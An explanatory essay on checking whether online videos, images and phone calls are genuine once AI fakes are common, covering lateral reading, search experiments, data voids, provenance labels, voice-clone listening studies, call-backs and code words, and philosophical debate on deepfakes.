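Education Week (2023) quotes Wineburg's view that students don't read laterally spontaneously but can learn to. Before the lessons, only 3 of 87 students in the nutrition course and 8 of 109 in the school study did so, even though both groups could search. In the tests after the lessons, students were shown a website and asked whether it was trustworthy, which is a strong hint to check. Someone watching a video on a phone gets no such hint, so the share who would search in daily life is probably much lower than the 77% and 61% who searched in these tests.

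In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026) argue that advice to consult other reports or fact-checkers demands too much time and effort from people scrolling through social media. Existing lessons also tend to recommend several things at once, and one well-known set contains ten tips. The researchers tested a much simpler lesson in the Netherlands, a Dutch rhyme that means "Does it feel odd? That means it is not true!"

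People who learned the rhyme did better than both the control group and people who received conventional advice, but only immediately afterwards, so an easy rule did not guarantee a lasting effect. The rule also relies on plausibility alone, so it would mislead people about surprising real events and believable fakes.

Dobber and colleagues note that few studies test whether conventional lessons have long-term effects. When the Italian researchers followed up after one to four weeks, they could no longer detect a benefit, even among the students who had read laterally. In *Debunking “Fake News” on Social Media*, however, Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues (2023) found that a media-literacy lesson helped people tell false information from correct information both immediately and two weeks later. These mixed results don't show how often people would need a refresher.

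Few people have had such training. *The Potential for Media Literacy* (2025) cites a 2021 survey in 11 countries, in which 9% of Europeans aged 16 to 70 had received training in using online tools.

### What carries over to realistic fake videos

None of the trials described here tested people on realistic synthetic video. The meta-analysis covered lessons on judging the credibility of texts. The school district's test came closest. It used a photograph that an unknown Twitter user said showed the effects of the Syrian civil war, and another that an anonymous user said showed plants damaged by the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Students had to recognise that the posts gave too little information to judge.

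Breakstone and colleagues also describe a 2019 survey in which 3,446 American high school students saw a Facebook video that claimed to show ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The footage was real but came from Russia, and a search for "2016 voter fraud video" would have shown this. Fifty-two per cent of the students called the video "strong evidence" of voter fraud in the United States. The survey measured how untrained people respond to a misleading video, but it did not test whether training would help.

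There is still good reason to think lateral reading would help with synthetic video. The websites in Wineburg and McGrew's study were, in effect, perfect fakes of independent institutions, because nothing on the page exposed them. The historians who examined the page more closely were like viewers searching a flawless video for artifacts, while the fact-checkers succeeded by looking elsewhere. By doing the same, a viewer could find out that Aussie News Today, the page that passed off AI images as photographs of real events, was run from Sri Lanka.

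The main obstacle is that videos often come from accounts that nobody has written about. The size of this problem can be estimated with the rumours about the politician and the nurse. Once fakes were common, 420 of the 1,000 rumours had a video, and 180 of those 420 were true. Suppose the viewer looks up each account, with these invented results:

| What the viewer finds about the account | True rumours | False rumours | Chance that the rumour is true |
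|---|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a local news outlet that other outlets cite | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Nothing | 99 | 156 | 39% |
| Others have reported it for posting fabricated stories | 9 | 72 | 11% |

When the check finds something, it moves the probability from 43% to either 86% or 11%. But in 255 of the 420 cases it finds nothing, and the probability barely changes. The share of fruitless searches could be higher if most clips in someone's feed come from strangers.

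Forgers could also imitate a trustworthy source. If they set up enough convincing local news sites that 48 of the false rumours, instead of 12, appeared to come from a reputable outlet, the 86% figure would fall to 60%. Readers therefore have to check what independent sites say about an outlet instead of relying on its own "About" page. Forgers can easily generate a newsroom's website, but they would find it much harder to get established newspapers to cite it.

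A good reputation also doesn't guarantee that a clip is genuine. A careful outlet can be fooled by a submitted video, and an honest person can share a fake without knowing it. Looking up the account that posted a clip shows how reliable that account usually is, but whoever made the recording may be much more or less reliable. If the search finds nothing about the account, the viewer can still look for other reports of the event.

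## Searching for other reports of the same event

People can look for other reports of an event, which is called claim search, without knowing anything about the account that posted it. If a politician really shouted at a nurse, somebody else probably heard it and may have told a reporter. Social media companies, civil society groups and government agencies encourage this kind of search. Yet in five experiments, people who searched became more likely to believe false stories.

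### Turning a clip into a search

For the hospital clip, a claim search has four steps:

1. Turn the clip into a statement that could be wrong. "Politicians despise nurses" is too vague to check. "The politician shouted at a nurse in the county hospital on Tuesday" names a person, an act, a place and a day.
2. Search in neutral words, such as the politician's name, the hospital's name and "nurse". Words from an angry caption, such as "meltdown" or "cover-up", tend to bring up pages by people who already agree with it.
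3. Open the reports and work out how each writer knows. Look for one who spoke to a patient, not one who only says that a video "appears to show" the incident.
4. If there are no reports, ask whether there ought to be some.

Some clips can't be checked this way because neither the footage nor the caption gives a name, place or date to search for. A successful search confirms only that the event happened. The recording may still be fake, like the AI-made clip of the Nepal floods.

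### Why searching made false stories more believable

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports the five experiments, which tested what happens when people check news before fact-checkers have published anything about it. Each day, the researchers took the most popular article from each of five groups of news sites, two mainstream and three low-quality. American participants usually saw the articles within two or three days of publication and rated the central claim as true, as false or misleading, or as impossible to determine. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles at about the same time, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

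The first and fifth experiments compared people who were encouraged or required to search online before answering with people who got no such instruction. In the other three, each participant judged an article, searched online, and judged it again.

| Experiment | Articles | Rise in false articles rated true | Rise in true articles rated true | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
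| 1 | Up to 48 hours old | 5.7 points | 7.2 points | +1.5 |
| 2 | Up to 48 hours old | 7.1 points | 2.1 points | −5.0 |
| 3 | The same articles, three to six months later | 6.6 points | 4.7 points | −1.9 |
| 4 | On COVID-19, up to 72 hours old | 6.7 points | 3.0 points | −3.7 |
| 5 | Up to 72 hours old, searched on Google | 10.7 points | 15 points | +4.3 |

In the first four experiments, belief in false articles rose by 18% to 22% relative to its starting level. In the first, for example, it rose 5.7 points, from about 30% of ratings to about 36%. In the second, 17.6% of those who had rightly called an article false or misleading switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched the other way.

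The last column, calculated by subtraction, suggests that searching did little for discernment. It mostly made people more likely to believe whatever they were checking, whereas general warnings about deepfakes make them less likely to. Belief rose most for true stories from low-quality outlets, by 8 to 23 points. For true stories from mainstream outlets, the change ranged from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of 9, perhaps because most people already believed them. So searching can lead readers to believe a true story from an outlet they would otherwise dismiss.

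The exact figures are uncertain. The fact-checkers often disagreed, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles that would still have been rated false if one fact-checker had changed their verdict, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. The researchers also chose the articles, whereas in daily life people choose what to look up. However, people in the control groups who searched unprompted were also more likely to believe false articles.

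Participants were encouraged to search but got no practice in choosing search terms and sources, which a full course would provide. The experiments therefore measure what happens when people follow only the advice to look something up. The experiments ended in 2021, before AI assistants were widely searching on people's behalf.

Another set of real-time experiments, *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, also found that encouraging people to search raised belief in both true and false news. Giving people the full article instead of only its headline and opening, or telling them the source, did help them tell true news from false. Reading past the headline may be an easier habit to teach than searching.

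### Confirming is easier than refuting

Young people in Italy and Switzerland did somewhat better than the American adults. *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news* (Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues, 2023) reports on 183 school and university students who judged up to six headlines with pictures, searched online, and judged them again. Three headlines were true, including one about prisoners tortured with the children's song "Baby Shark", and three were false, including one about coconut oil as a defence against COVID-19. After searching, students believed the true headlines clearly more, but their belief in the false ones did not change detectably (p = 0.79).

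On average, only 39% of the participants who did a task carried out the search, so the results describe the more willing students. The study also had no comparison group that judged the items twice without searching. The pattern still makes sense, because a true story usually has other reports to find, while most false stories never get a fact-check and newspapers don't report on events that didn't happen. The claim-search arm of the German trial also fits this pattern, since it mainly raised trust in trustworthy sources.

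Searching can lower belief when good refutations exist. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then looked for information online. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and their rating of the speaker also fell. They seem to have had doubts before searching, which would have made them more likely to look for a refutation. The study is a useful counterexample because it used video, although the videos misled through the speakers' claims rather than synthetic footage.

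### Data voids

A data void is a search topic with few reliable pages, so unreliable ones fill the results. Aslett and colleagues looked for data voids directly in their fifth experiment. A browser plug-in recorded the first ten Google results that participants saw, and the researchers graded the news sites using NewsGuard, whose journalists score sites from 0 to 100. Among people checking a false article, 38% saw at least one site scoring below 60, compared with 15% of people checking a true one.

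Searching misled the people who saw poor results. When at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable sites, participants believed the false article more than the control group did, by 0.29 standard deviations. When all ten results came from sites scoring above 85, they believed it about as often as people who hadn't searched, not less often. Presumably many of those reliable pages covered the general subject without addressing the false claim. This comparison can't prove that the poor results caused the belief, because Google's results depended on what people typed, and people who type different things may differ in other ways.

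When people copied a false article's headline or web address into the search box, 77% of those searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap comes from searches finding the original article, but with the original excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%.

One article in the experiment claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 lockdowns and vaccine mandates. When participants searched for "famine" without "engineered", none of their searches returned an unreliable site. With the extra word, 63% did. Search engines look for pages that match the search terms, and reputable outlets had no reason to write "engineered famine". Searching for the phrase therefore led people to outlets that were pushing the story.

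Publishers of such stories can create the effect deliberately by repeating a distinctive phrase and urging readers to look it up. They also reuse one another's articles, so one made-up story can fill several places on the results page. Aslett and colleagues add that fact-checks often take days or weeks to appear. In their third experiment, however, searching still raised belief in the same false articles months later.

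Better search terms would help somewhat. Pasted headlines and addresses made up about 9% of searches. In 1,000 searches about false articles, about 260 would return an unreliable site, 69 of them from the 90 pasted searches and 191 from the other 910. If everyone had used their own words and got the lower rate, the total would have fallen to about 210. *Do Your Own Research*, an earlier version of the paper, recommends teaching people to choose search terms as well as telling them to search.

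For a video, the caption and hashtags take the place of the headline. Someone who copies them into a search box would probably find accounts spreading the same clip, although these experiments tested articles, not synthetic video.

### Two reports, or one report twice

Search results that all agree can be strong or weak evidence, depending on where the reports come from. Suppose the viewer of the hospital video, who puts the odds that the incident happened at 3 to 4 (43%), finds two newspaper reports of it. Each report is five times as likely to appear if the incident happened as if it didn't.

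If the reports are independent, because one reporter spoke to a patient and the other to a porter, their ratios multiply to 25 and the odds become 75 to 4, or about 95%. If the second newspaper copied the first, the ratio stays at 5 and the odds become 15 to 4, or about 79%.

In general, the ratio for two reports together is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second given that the first already exists. A copy appears whenever the original does, whether the story is true or false, so its ratio is 1. Reports can also be partly independent. Suppose the second newspaper sees the first report but telephones the hospital before printing, and would print the story 90% of the time if the incident happened and 45% if it didn't. Its ratio is then 2, the combined ratio is 10, and the probability that the incident happened is 88%.

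A reader who mistakes copies for independent reports becomes far too confident. Counting four copies as four separate reports would multiply the odds by 625 and raise the probability to 99.8%, when the correct figure is still 79%.

Common signs of a shared origin are identical quotations, the same photograph, a news agency's name under the headline, and links that all lead back to one post. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelling of the nurse's name, is especially strong evidence because two reporters would rarely make it separately. But a shared origin doesn't make a report unreliable. An agency story printed in fifty newspapers counts as one report, but its ratio may be much higher than 5 if the agency had a reporter in the ward.

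### When someone manufactures the other reports

Forgers can create reports that look independent. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", that used ChatGPT to help place articles by seven invented journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI could not identify the operators, who acted like a commercial firm running a campaign for hire.

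The operators adapted each draft to an outlet's submission rules and had ChatGPT write the covering email to the editor. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traces how one opinion column, by an invented freelance writer called Ervin B. Hoskins, reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly in Florida. The publisher did not check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with material for years. PeaceVoice did not know Hoskins was invented either.

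The articles mostly argued about the war between Iran, Israel and the United States. Some of the arguments may have been reasonable, but the operators faked the number of people making them. Someone who searched for an opinion on the war and found it under several bylines in several countries could easily have mistaken this for agreement among independent writers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one outlet, the Middle East Monitor, published at least 21 articles under four of the seven fake bylines.

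Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, advises readers to give bylines a second look. That would not have been enough here, because searching for some of these names turned up earlier articles, a biography and social media profiles, all from the same operators. The useful evidence came from sources the operators didn't control. For instance, the platform's information about Hoskins's accounts indicated activity from Iran, although his biography called him an American.

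The same method could support an invented event, and it would do most harm to readers who rely on two reports agreeing. In the hospital example, a ratio of 5 could mean that each newspaper carries the story for 50% of true rumours and 10% of false ones. If they report independently, both carry it for 25% of true rumours and 1% of false ones, a ratio of 25. If one operator gets stories into both newspapers for a tenth of the false rumours, both would carry the story for about 11% of false rumours, and the ratio would drop to about 2.3. For a viewer who finds both reports, the probability that the story is true would then be 63% instead of 95%.

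Operators can also stage a real event and let genuine journalists report it. In reports to their superiors, Russian operatives said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. NPR says a Peruvian outlet reported one such school event. A Polish report on it then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. A claim search would have correctly confirmed that the event took place, but not shown who had arranged it.

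Such operations take more work than posting a clip, so most forgers probably won't bother for a minor rumour. But OpenAI also found that the campaigns that got false narratives into established outlets seemed to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts, so forgers with money have a reason to try.

### When silence counts as evidence

In 2017, Facebook told its users that a story may be false if no other reputable source is reporting it. This was one of its tips for spotting false news, which Aslett and colleagues cite. The advice is more useful when other reputable sources would be likely to report the story if it were true.

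For each of three clips, the table shows the likelihood ratio of finding no other reports of the event. The figures are invented and assume a starting probability of 43% and a search made the next day.

| What the clip shows | Chance of no reliable reports if it happened | Chance of no reliable reports if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge collapsing in a large city | 1% | 99% | 0.01 | Under 1% |
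| The politician shouting in a crowded ward | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 14% |
| The politician shouting in an empty corridor | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 41% |

A public event with many witnesses should leave other traces. When a bridge falls, drivers call the police, traffic backs up, and other people film it. Finding none of these traces would have been strong evidence against the invented bridge collapse in Chongqing, however good the footage looked. Finding no other report of the outburst in the corridor is almost no evidence against it, because the nurse may have been the only person who saw it.

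The percentages in the first column should be higher for events in a town with no local newspaper or a country where the authorities control the press, and for a viewer who searches only in English for an event in Indonesia. They are close to 100% for almost any event in its first few minutes, because reports take time to appear.

In a data void, readers can easily miss that no reliable outlet has reported a story, because the results page is full of links repeating it. A missing fact-check, by contrast, does almost nothing to support a story, since fact-checkers never get to most false ones.

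## Tracing a clip or a call to the person behind it

When no outlet has reported an incident, a viewer can still try to reach the person who filmed it by working backwards from a post. The recipient of a phone call also has to trace it to a person, because a familiar voice may belong to somebody else.

### Working back through one clip

Suppose the viewer sees a repost of the video of the politician and the nurse, with a caption but no name. The viewer puts the chance that the incident happened at 43%, as before.

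The usual first step is a reverse image search, in which the user submits a picture and the search engine returns pages with the same picture or similar ones. For a video, the user submits a few still frames. If the clip turns up in a post from three years ago, a caption that presents it as recent is false, even if the footage is genuine. An older copy would have been enough to disprove the claim about the red lights over RAF Lakenheath.

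Finding no earlier copy is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how forgers work. Suppose that 60% of the videos attached to false rumours are old footage with a new caption, and that a search finds the old copy 80% of the time. The search then comes up empty for 52% of false videos and, say, 99% of true ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, which raises the viewer's probability that the video is true from 43% to 59%. If generators become so convenient that only 10% of false videos reuse old footage, the search comes up empty for 92% of them, because newly generated clips have no earlier copy. The probability then rises only to 45%.

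Reverse image search can still expose fakes made from real pictures. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph that somebody in China submitted as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard. An AI tool had removed two parked vehicles that were in the original. Even if the edited version looked perfect, anyone with both pictures could see what had changed.

The earliest copy that a search finds may itself be a repost, and search engines don't index clips shared in private groups. The viewer then has to ask the poster where the clip came from, and repeat the question with whoever the poster names. The most useful questions are ones that somebody who was there could answer and a reposter couldn't, such as what happened in the minute before the clip starts, or whether they took any other pictures. A determined forger can still invent the answers and generate footage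 of the earlier minute, and a real witness may refuse to reply, since a nurse who films a visitor, for example, could lose her job.

Other people may have filmed the same scene, though nobody else was in the empty corridor to do so. Two recordings from different positions have to agree on who stood where and when each person spoke, and a contradiction shows that something is wrong with at least one. Agreement used to be strong evidence because faking it took a lot of work. One operator can now generate several matching angles, so agreement helps only if the viewer can establish that the recordings came from separate people.

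Geolocation means working out where someone filmed a clip by comparing what it shows with maps and photographs of the place. A viewer might match a window and a fire door to the hospital's own pictures, then check the angle of the light against the stated time. A mismatch can refute the caption, but a match is only weak evidence for it. The reference pictures may be synthetic too. In July 2026, according to Wu and colleagues, Google launched an image-generation tool in Google Earth and withdrew it within a day, after misleading reconstructions spread from it.

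Finally, the viewer or a reporter can ask the people shown. The politician's denial would add little, but an admission would be nearly conclusive, since hardly anyone admits to an outburst that never happened. The hospital may have a visitors' record and no wish to protect the politician, but it may decline to discuss anything that happens on a ward. Official answers also take time. Wu and colleagues recount that the fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023 coincided with a brief fall in share prices before official denials took effect.

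Yu and colleagues collected 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online. Human reviewers admitted an image only if something outside its appearance established how it was made, such as a disclosure by its creator, a comparison with the original photograph, a visible generation mark or a published investigation. For 37% of these images, at least three quarters of the automated detectors they tested returned "real", so tracing settled many cases that most detectors got wrong. The collection can't show how often tracing succeeds, though, because it leaves out every image that nobody managed to trace. Yu and colleagues also note that a small edit may come to light only days after publication, when a reporter finds the original.

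### Content Credentials and watermarks

Provenance tools are meant to save people some of this work by recording a file's origin when someone creates it. Ordinary users encounter two kinds, signed records and invisible watermarks.

Content Credentials are signed histories of a file that follow a specification by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program records details such as which device captured the file, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. A viewer's software can check the signature and detect certain later changes. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the first consumer camera with this feature was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023. Adobe's programs and several image generators also attach credentials.

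*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specification, finds only two security claims in it: checking software can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to some parts of the file. The specification exempts other parts of the file from that protection. C2PA's designers did not intend it to establish authenticity, although promotional material has sometimes given the public that impression.

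A valid credential from a camera is therefore good evidence that this camera made the file, but it can't rule out that someone filmed a screen showing a generated video, or that the politician and the nurse were actors.

An invisible watermark is a pattern that a generator adds to the pixels, too faint for people to see but detectable with the right detector software. Google uses one called SynthID, and OpenAI now adds it to its images alongside Content Credentials. Finding the pattern is strong evidence that a participating generator produced or altered the file. Wu and colleagues report that Google's detector helped debunk a hoax photograph of a senator in hospital.

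Detecting a watermark doesn't show how much AI contributed to an image. A real photograph sharpened with AI could carry the same mark as an invented scene. Someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph could run it through an AI editor, circulate the marked copy and cite the watermark as proof that the photograph was fake. Viewers would have to find the unmarked original to see what had happened.

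A missing mark still proves little, since screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip credentials. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues. The auditors uploaded files carrying standard provenance signals, and the platforms labelled only 61% of them. Experts had also identified deepfakes on the platforms in contexts where the harm could be widespread, and only 33% of those carried a label.

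Suppose a viewer thinks a picture is equally likely to be AI-made or genuine, and sees no label. If 67% of such deepfakes and all genuine pictures go unlabelled, the chance that this one is fake falls from 50% to 40%. That drop applies to the average deepfake. A forger who uses an unmarked generator or posts a screenshot never leaves a label, so for that forger's pictures the chance stays at 50%.

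### Whether people notice the marks and understand them

People scrolling through a feed see whatever provenance information the platform displays. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes how five platforms labeled the same AI-generated image, which carried Content Credentials, when it was posted in February 2026. LinkedIn automatically showed a credentials icon that viewers could select for details. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the label appeared after the person posting had opted in to it, which a forger presumably would not do. Viewers on those platforms also had to select the label or open a further menu to learn more.

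Creators who mean no harm also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. LeeYouk interviewed one who used AI to extend magazine pictures to fit a layout and didn't disclose it, fearing that people would think the whole post was AI and scroll past. That fear has some basis. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, which LeeYouk cites, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI.

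Viewers who do notice a label may draw the wrong conclusion from it. In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, also cited by LeeYouk, labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI-generated images, as intended. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Someone who made this mistake with the hospital rumour would trust a real photograph from a different day because it had no AI label.

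LeeYouk tested a more informative alternative to a yes-or-no label, a prototype in which creators described which parts of an image they had generated and why, and viewers could see each creator's past disclosures. Fifteen viewers used the disclosures to judge nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and some became more aware that a picture can be partly AI-made. They sensibly did not always trust what a picture showed just because they liked its disclosure. The study can't show how many users would notice such information in an ordinary feed, because it had only 15 participants and the researchers had asked them to assess the posts.

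### A familiar voice is weak evidence

Private messages and calls offer less to trace. When someone's daughter calls to ask for money, there is no earlier copy of the call to search for, no recording from another angle, and no news report to check. Many people fall back on recognising the voice, but software can now reproduce a voice from a few minutes of recorded speech or less.

Two experiments measured how well a voice clone passes for a particular person. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial ElevenLabs service, using two short prompts from each person. It then asked 304 listeners whether the same person was speaking in both recordings of a pair. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about 100 public figures, using clones from a newer service,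 Cartesia Sonic 3.

| What listeners heard | Called "same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Called "same person", Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners found the whole task harder, probably because the real recordings came from separate interviews and podcasts, where a person's voice and microphone can vary a lot. They also compared voices with others from people of the same sex, age group and accent group. The 59% for clones is therefore better compared with the 69% for real recordings, only ten points higher, than taken as a sign that clones had become less convincing.

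Dividing one row by another gives the likelihood ratio of recognising a voice. In Tang and Groh's data, listeners were 2.7 times as likely to recognise the right person as a different person, but only about 1.2 times as likely to recognise the right person as a clone. The medians from Barrington and colleagues also give 1.2. Recognising a voice is therefore some evidence that the speaker isn't a stranger talking naturally, but hardly any evidence that the speaker isn't a stranger using cloning software. A voice that sounds slightly wrong is also only weak evidence of a clone. Tang and Groh's listeners failed to recognise 41% of clones and 31% of real recordings, a ratio of 1.3.

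A parent would probably do better than these listeners. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the speaker, and people match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones, according to the paper. But a parent on a bad line who thinks a child is in trouble has less chance to listen carefully than a volunteer in an experiment. Neither study tested that situation.

Listening for signs of a machine also works poorly. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single recordings were real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones (d′ of about 0.72). At that accuracy, an "AI" verdict multiplies the odds that a voice is cloned by 1.9 (the likelihood ratio). People did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, which is a modest reason to keep a suspicious caller talking. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues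 (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that clones could sound as real as human voices, though not more real. Their listeners judged single sentences in October 2024. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from both the human and AI recordings, which made for a fair comparison of clean audio but may have taken away some of what makes a person sound human.

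A caller's "um" is now weak evidence that the caller is human, because anyone can type it into a script for an AI voice. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote pauses and filler words into scam call scripts, then had two people and two stock AI voices perform them. The 22 listeners often relied on pauses, fillers and emotion, and got 37.5% right, which is worse than guessing. Most of them judged six of the eight AI clips to be human and five of the eight human clips to be AI. The study is tiny, and people reading a scam script aloud may sound stilted.

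Fraudsters were using synthetic voices before most of these tests. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes a 2019 scam in which callers imitated an executive's voice and an energy firm lost €220,000. Wu and colleagues mention a more elaborate scheme against Fideuram, an Italian wealth manager, that combined cloned executive voices with messages from impersonated accounts. To an employee who doubted the call, the messages could have seemed to confirm it, although the same people were behind both.

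Barrington and colleagues recount that in January 2024 a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice told an estimated tens of thousands of Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, paid a magician $150 to make the recording with a voice-cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million and faced two dozen criminal charges, and the telecoms company that carried the calls was fined $1 million.

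### Calling back and asking for the word

Calling back means hanging up and ringing the person or organisation on a number the recipient already had or found independently, such as the one printed on a bank card. It works even if the forged voice is perfect, because a forger who controls an incoming call doesn't control where an outgoing call goes. If a caller imitates someone's daughter and asks for money, ringing the daughter's own number would reach her, and she could say whether she had made the request.

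Suppose that one in five urgent calls asking for money in a relative's voice is genuine, and that a genuine call is 1.2 times as likely as a cloned one to sound like the relative. Recognising the voice then raises the probability that the call is genuine from 20% to 23%. Suppose the recipient instead rings the relative's usual number. If the first call was genuine, the relative confirms it 95% of the time. If it was a clone, somebody still confirms it 1% of the time, because the forger has taken over the number. Confirmation is therefore 95 times as likely for a genuine call, and it raises the probability from 20% to 96% without counting the voice. These figures are invented, but a better clone would change only the 1.2.

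Call-backs fail when the recipient takes the number from the caller. Redialling the last incoming number is better than doing what the caller says but is still risky, since callers can falsify the number on the screen. A forger who has hijacked the relative's phone number or messaging account will receive the call-back or the message. The relative may also not answer. Forgers can plan for that by claiming that the relative has lost her phone and is using a friend's, which would explain the silence. In that case the recipient can try someone else who would know where she is.

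The most common failure is probably that people never hang up. An urgent story gives them a reason to stay on the line, and hanging up on a relative who may really be frightened feels cruel. It helps if the family agrees on the rule beforehand, so that nobody takes offence.

An agreed code word can verify some calls that a call-back can't, such as one from a borrowed phone. The family chooses a word in person, and anyone who rings with an urgent request has to give it. A perfect voice doesn't help a forger who doesn't know the word. If 80% of real relatives remember it and 2% of forgers have found it out, the right word is 40 times as likely to come from a relative as from a forger, and hearing it raises the probability that the call is genuine from 20% to 91%. The wrong word, or none, lowers it to about 5%.

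These numbers depend on the word being both secret and easy to remember, and those requirements conflict somewhat. A pet's name is easy to remember, but the family may have posted it on social media. A random phrase is safer, but a relative who has just had a car crash may forget it. If the family shares the word in a group chat, anyone who breaks into one member's account can read it. A forger can also get it by calling the father in the daughter's voice and asking him to remind her what it was. The person who receives the call should therefore ask for the word and never say it first or confirm a guess. The family should change the word after any call where someone uses it.

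Both habits also work for written messages. A message from a friend's usual account shows only that someone has access to that account, so the recipient should ring the friend instead of replying in the same chat. When a friend forwards an alarming clip, ringing them usually confirms only that they sent it, so it is more useful to ask who sent it to them.

Organisations can go further because they keep records. For payments, Wu and colleagues recommend a direct call-back, signed transaction logs and approval by more than one person. An accounts clerk who receives a screenshot of a transfer can check the ledger for the transfer. In a scheme like the one against Fideuram, a second approver would help only if that person made a separate check, because two people who had each read messages from the same impostor would both approve.

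Call-backs and code words confirm only identity. A real relative may be unknowingly passing on someone else's lie, and a real executive may be stealing from the company. The listening experiments didn't measure how often these habits stop fraud, so the case for them rests on reasoning about how they work.

### What a recording is worth once anyone can make one

The habits in this section rely on trust in a person, a phone number or an institution instead of trust in how a recording looks or sounds. Philosophers disagree about whether that change is a serious loss.

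Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry to viewers. The fall in the likelihood ratio from 90 to 3 in the hospital example is such a loss. Fallis adds that people may lose knowledge even when they believe a genuine video, because watching videos is no longer a reliable way to form beliefs.

That loss need not spread to every video. Harris, who develops Fallis's argument, points out that fakes of politicians do little to weaken videos of your friends as evidence, because only relevant fakes matter. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, the reply suggesting that the threat may be negligible, accepts that false positives may increase. Harris also considers whether fakes must exist to do damage. If a banknote were very easy to counterfeit, its appearance would be poor evidence that it was genuine, even if nobody had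 yet forged one. But people can easily forge photographs and have always been able to lie, and it seems wrong to conclude that nobody ever learns anything from a photograph or a conversation.

Regina Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings support testimony, meaning knowledge that people get from one another's word, in two ways. First, recordings can correct false testimony after the fact. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks of handing it over. Second, people who know that someone may be recording have a reason to be truthful and careful, whatever their character. Rini thinks this deterrent effect matters more, at least for public events.

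Rini describes a 2018 case in which a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her in an interview, and released a recording she had made on her phone. He said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because "I can only hear my voice through my own body". The public didn't believe him, and he soon had to resign. Today he could say the voice was a clone, and the listening tests suggest that people couldn't refute him by ear.

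According to Rini, viewers could once rely on their own eyes when watching a video, much as if they had been present. Once fakes are a real possibility, they must trust the person who made the video or reason about how likely it is to be fake. The recording then becomes another form of testimony, and Rini doubts that it can still serve as an independent check on what people say.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, replies that recordings never worked in the way Rini describes, drawing on the philosophers Dominic Lopes and Sandy Goldberg. Lopes observes that people went on trusting news photographs after digital editing made manipulation easy, because newsrooms regard manipulation as misconduct and punish it. Goldberg points out that someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, tested and maintained it, even without knowing who they are.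 Habgood-Coote concludes that a viewer of a video has always relied on a whole practice of filming, editing and publishing, with rules that other people enforce. Deceptive deepfakes break those rules and make videos less trustworthy, but people have manipulated photographs throughout the history of photography. The remedy is mainly to maintain and enforce the rules, instead of waiting for better detection software.

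Habgood-Coote also questions whether recordings have to be a special foundation. People's accounts can check one another, as two independent reports do, so a recording treated as testimony can still expose a lie. Similarly, a viewer tracing the hospital clip weighs the account of the person who filmed it against those of the hospital, the patients and the politician, and none of them has to be beyond doubt.

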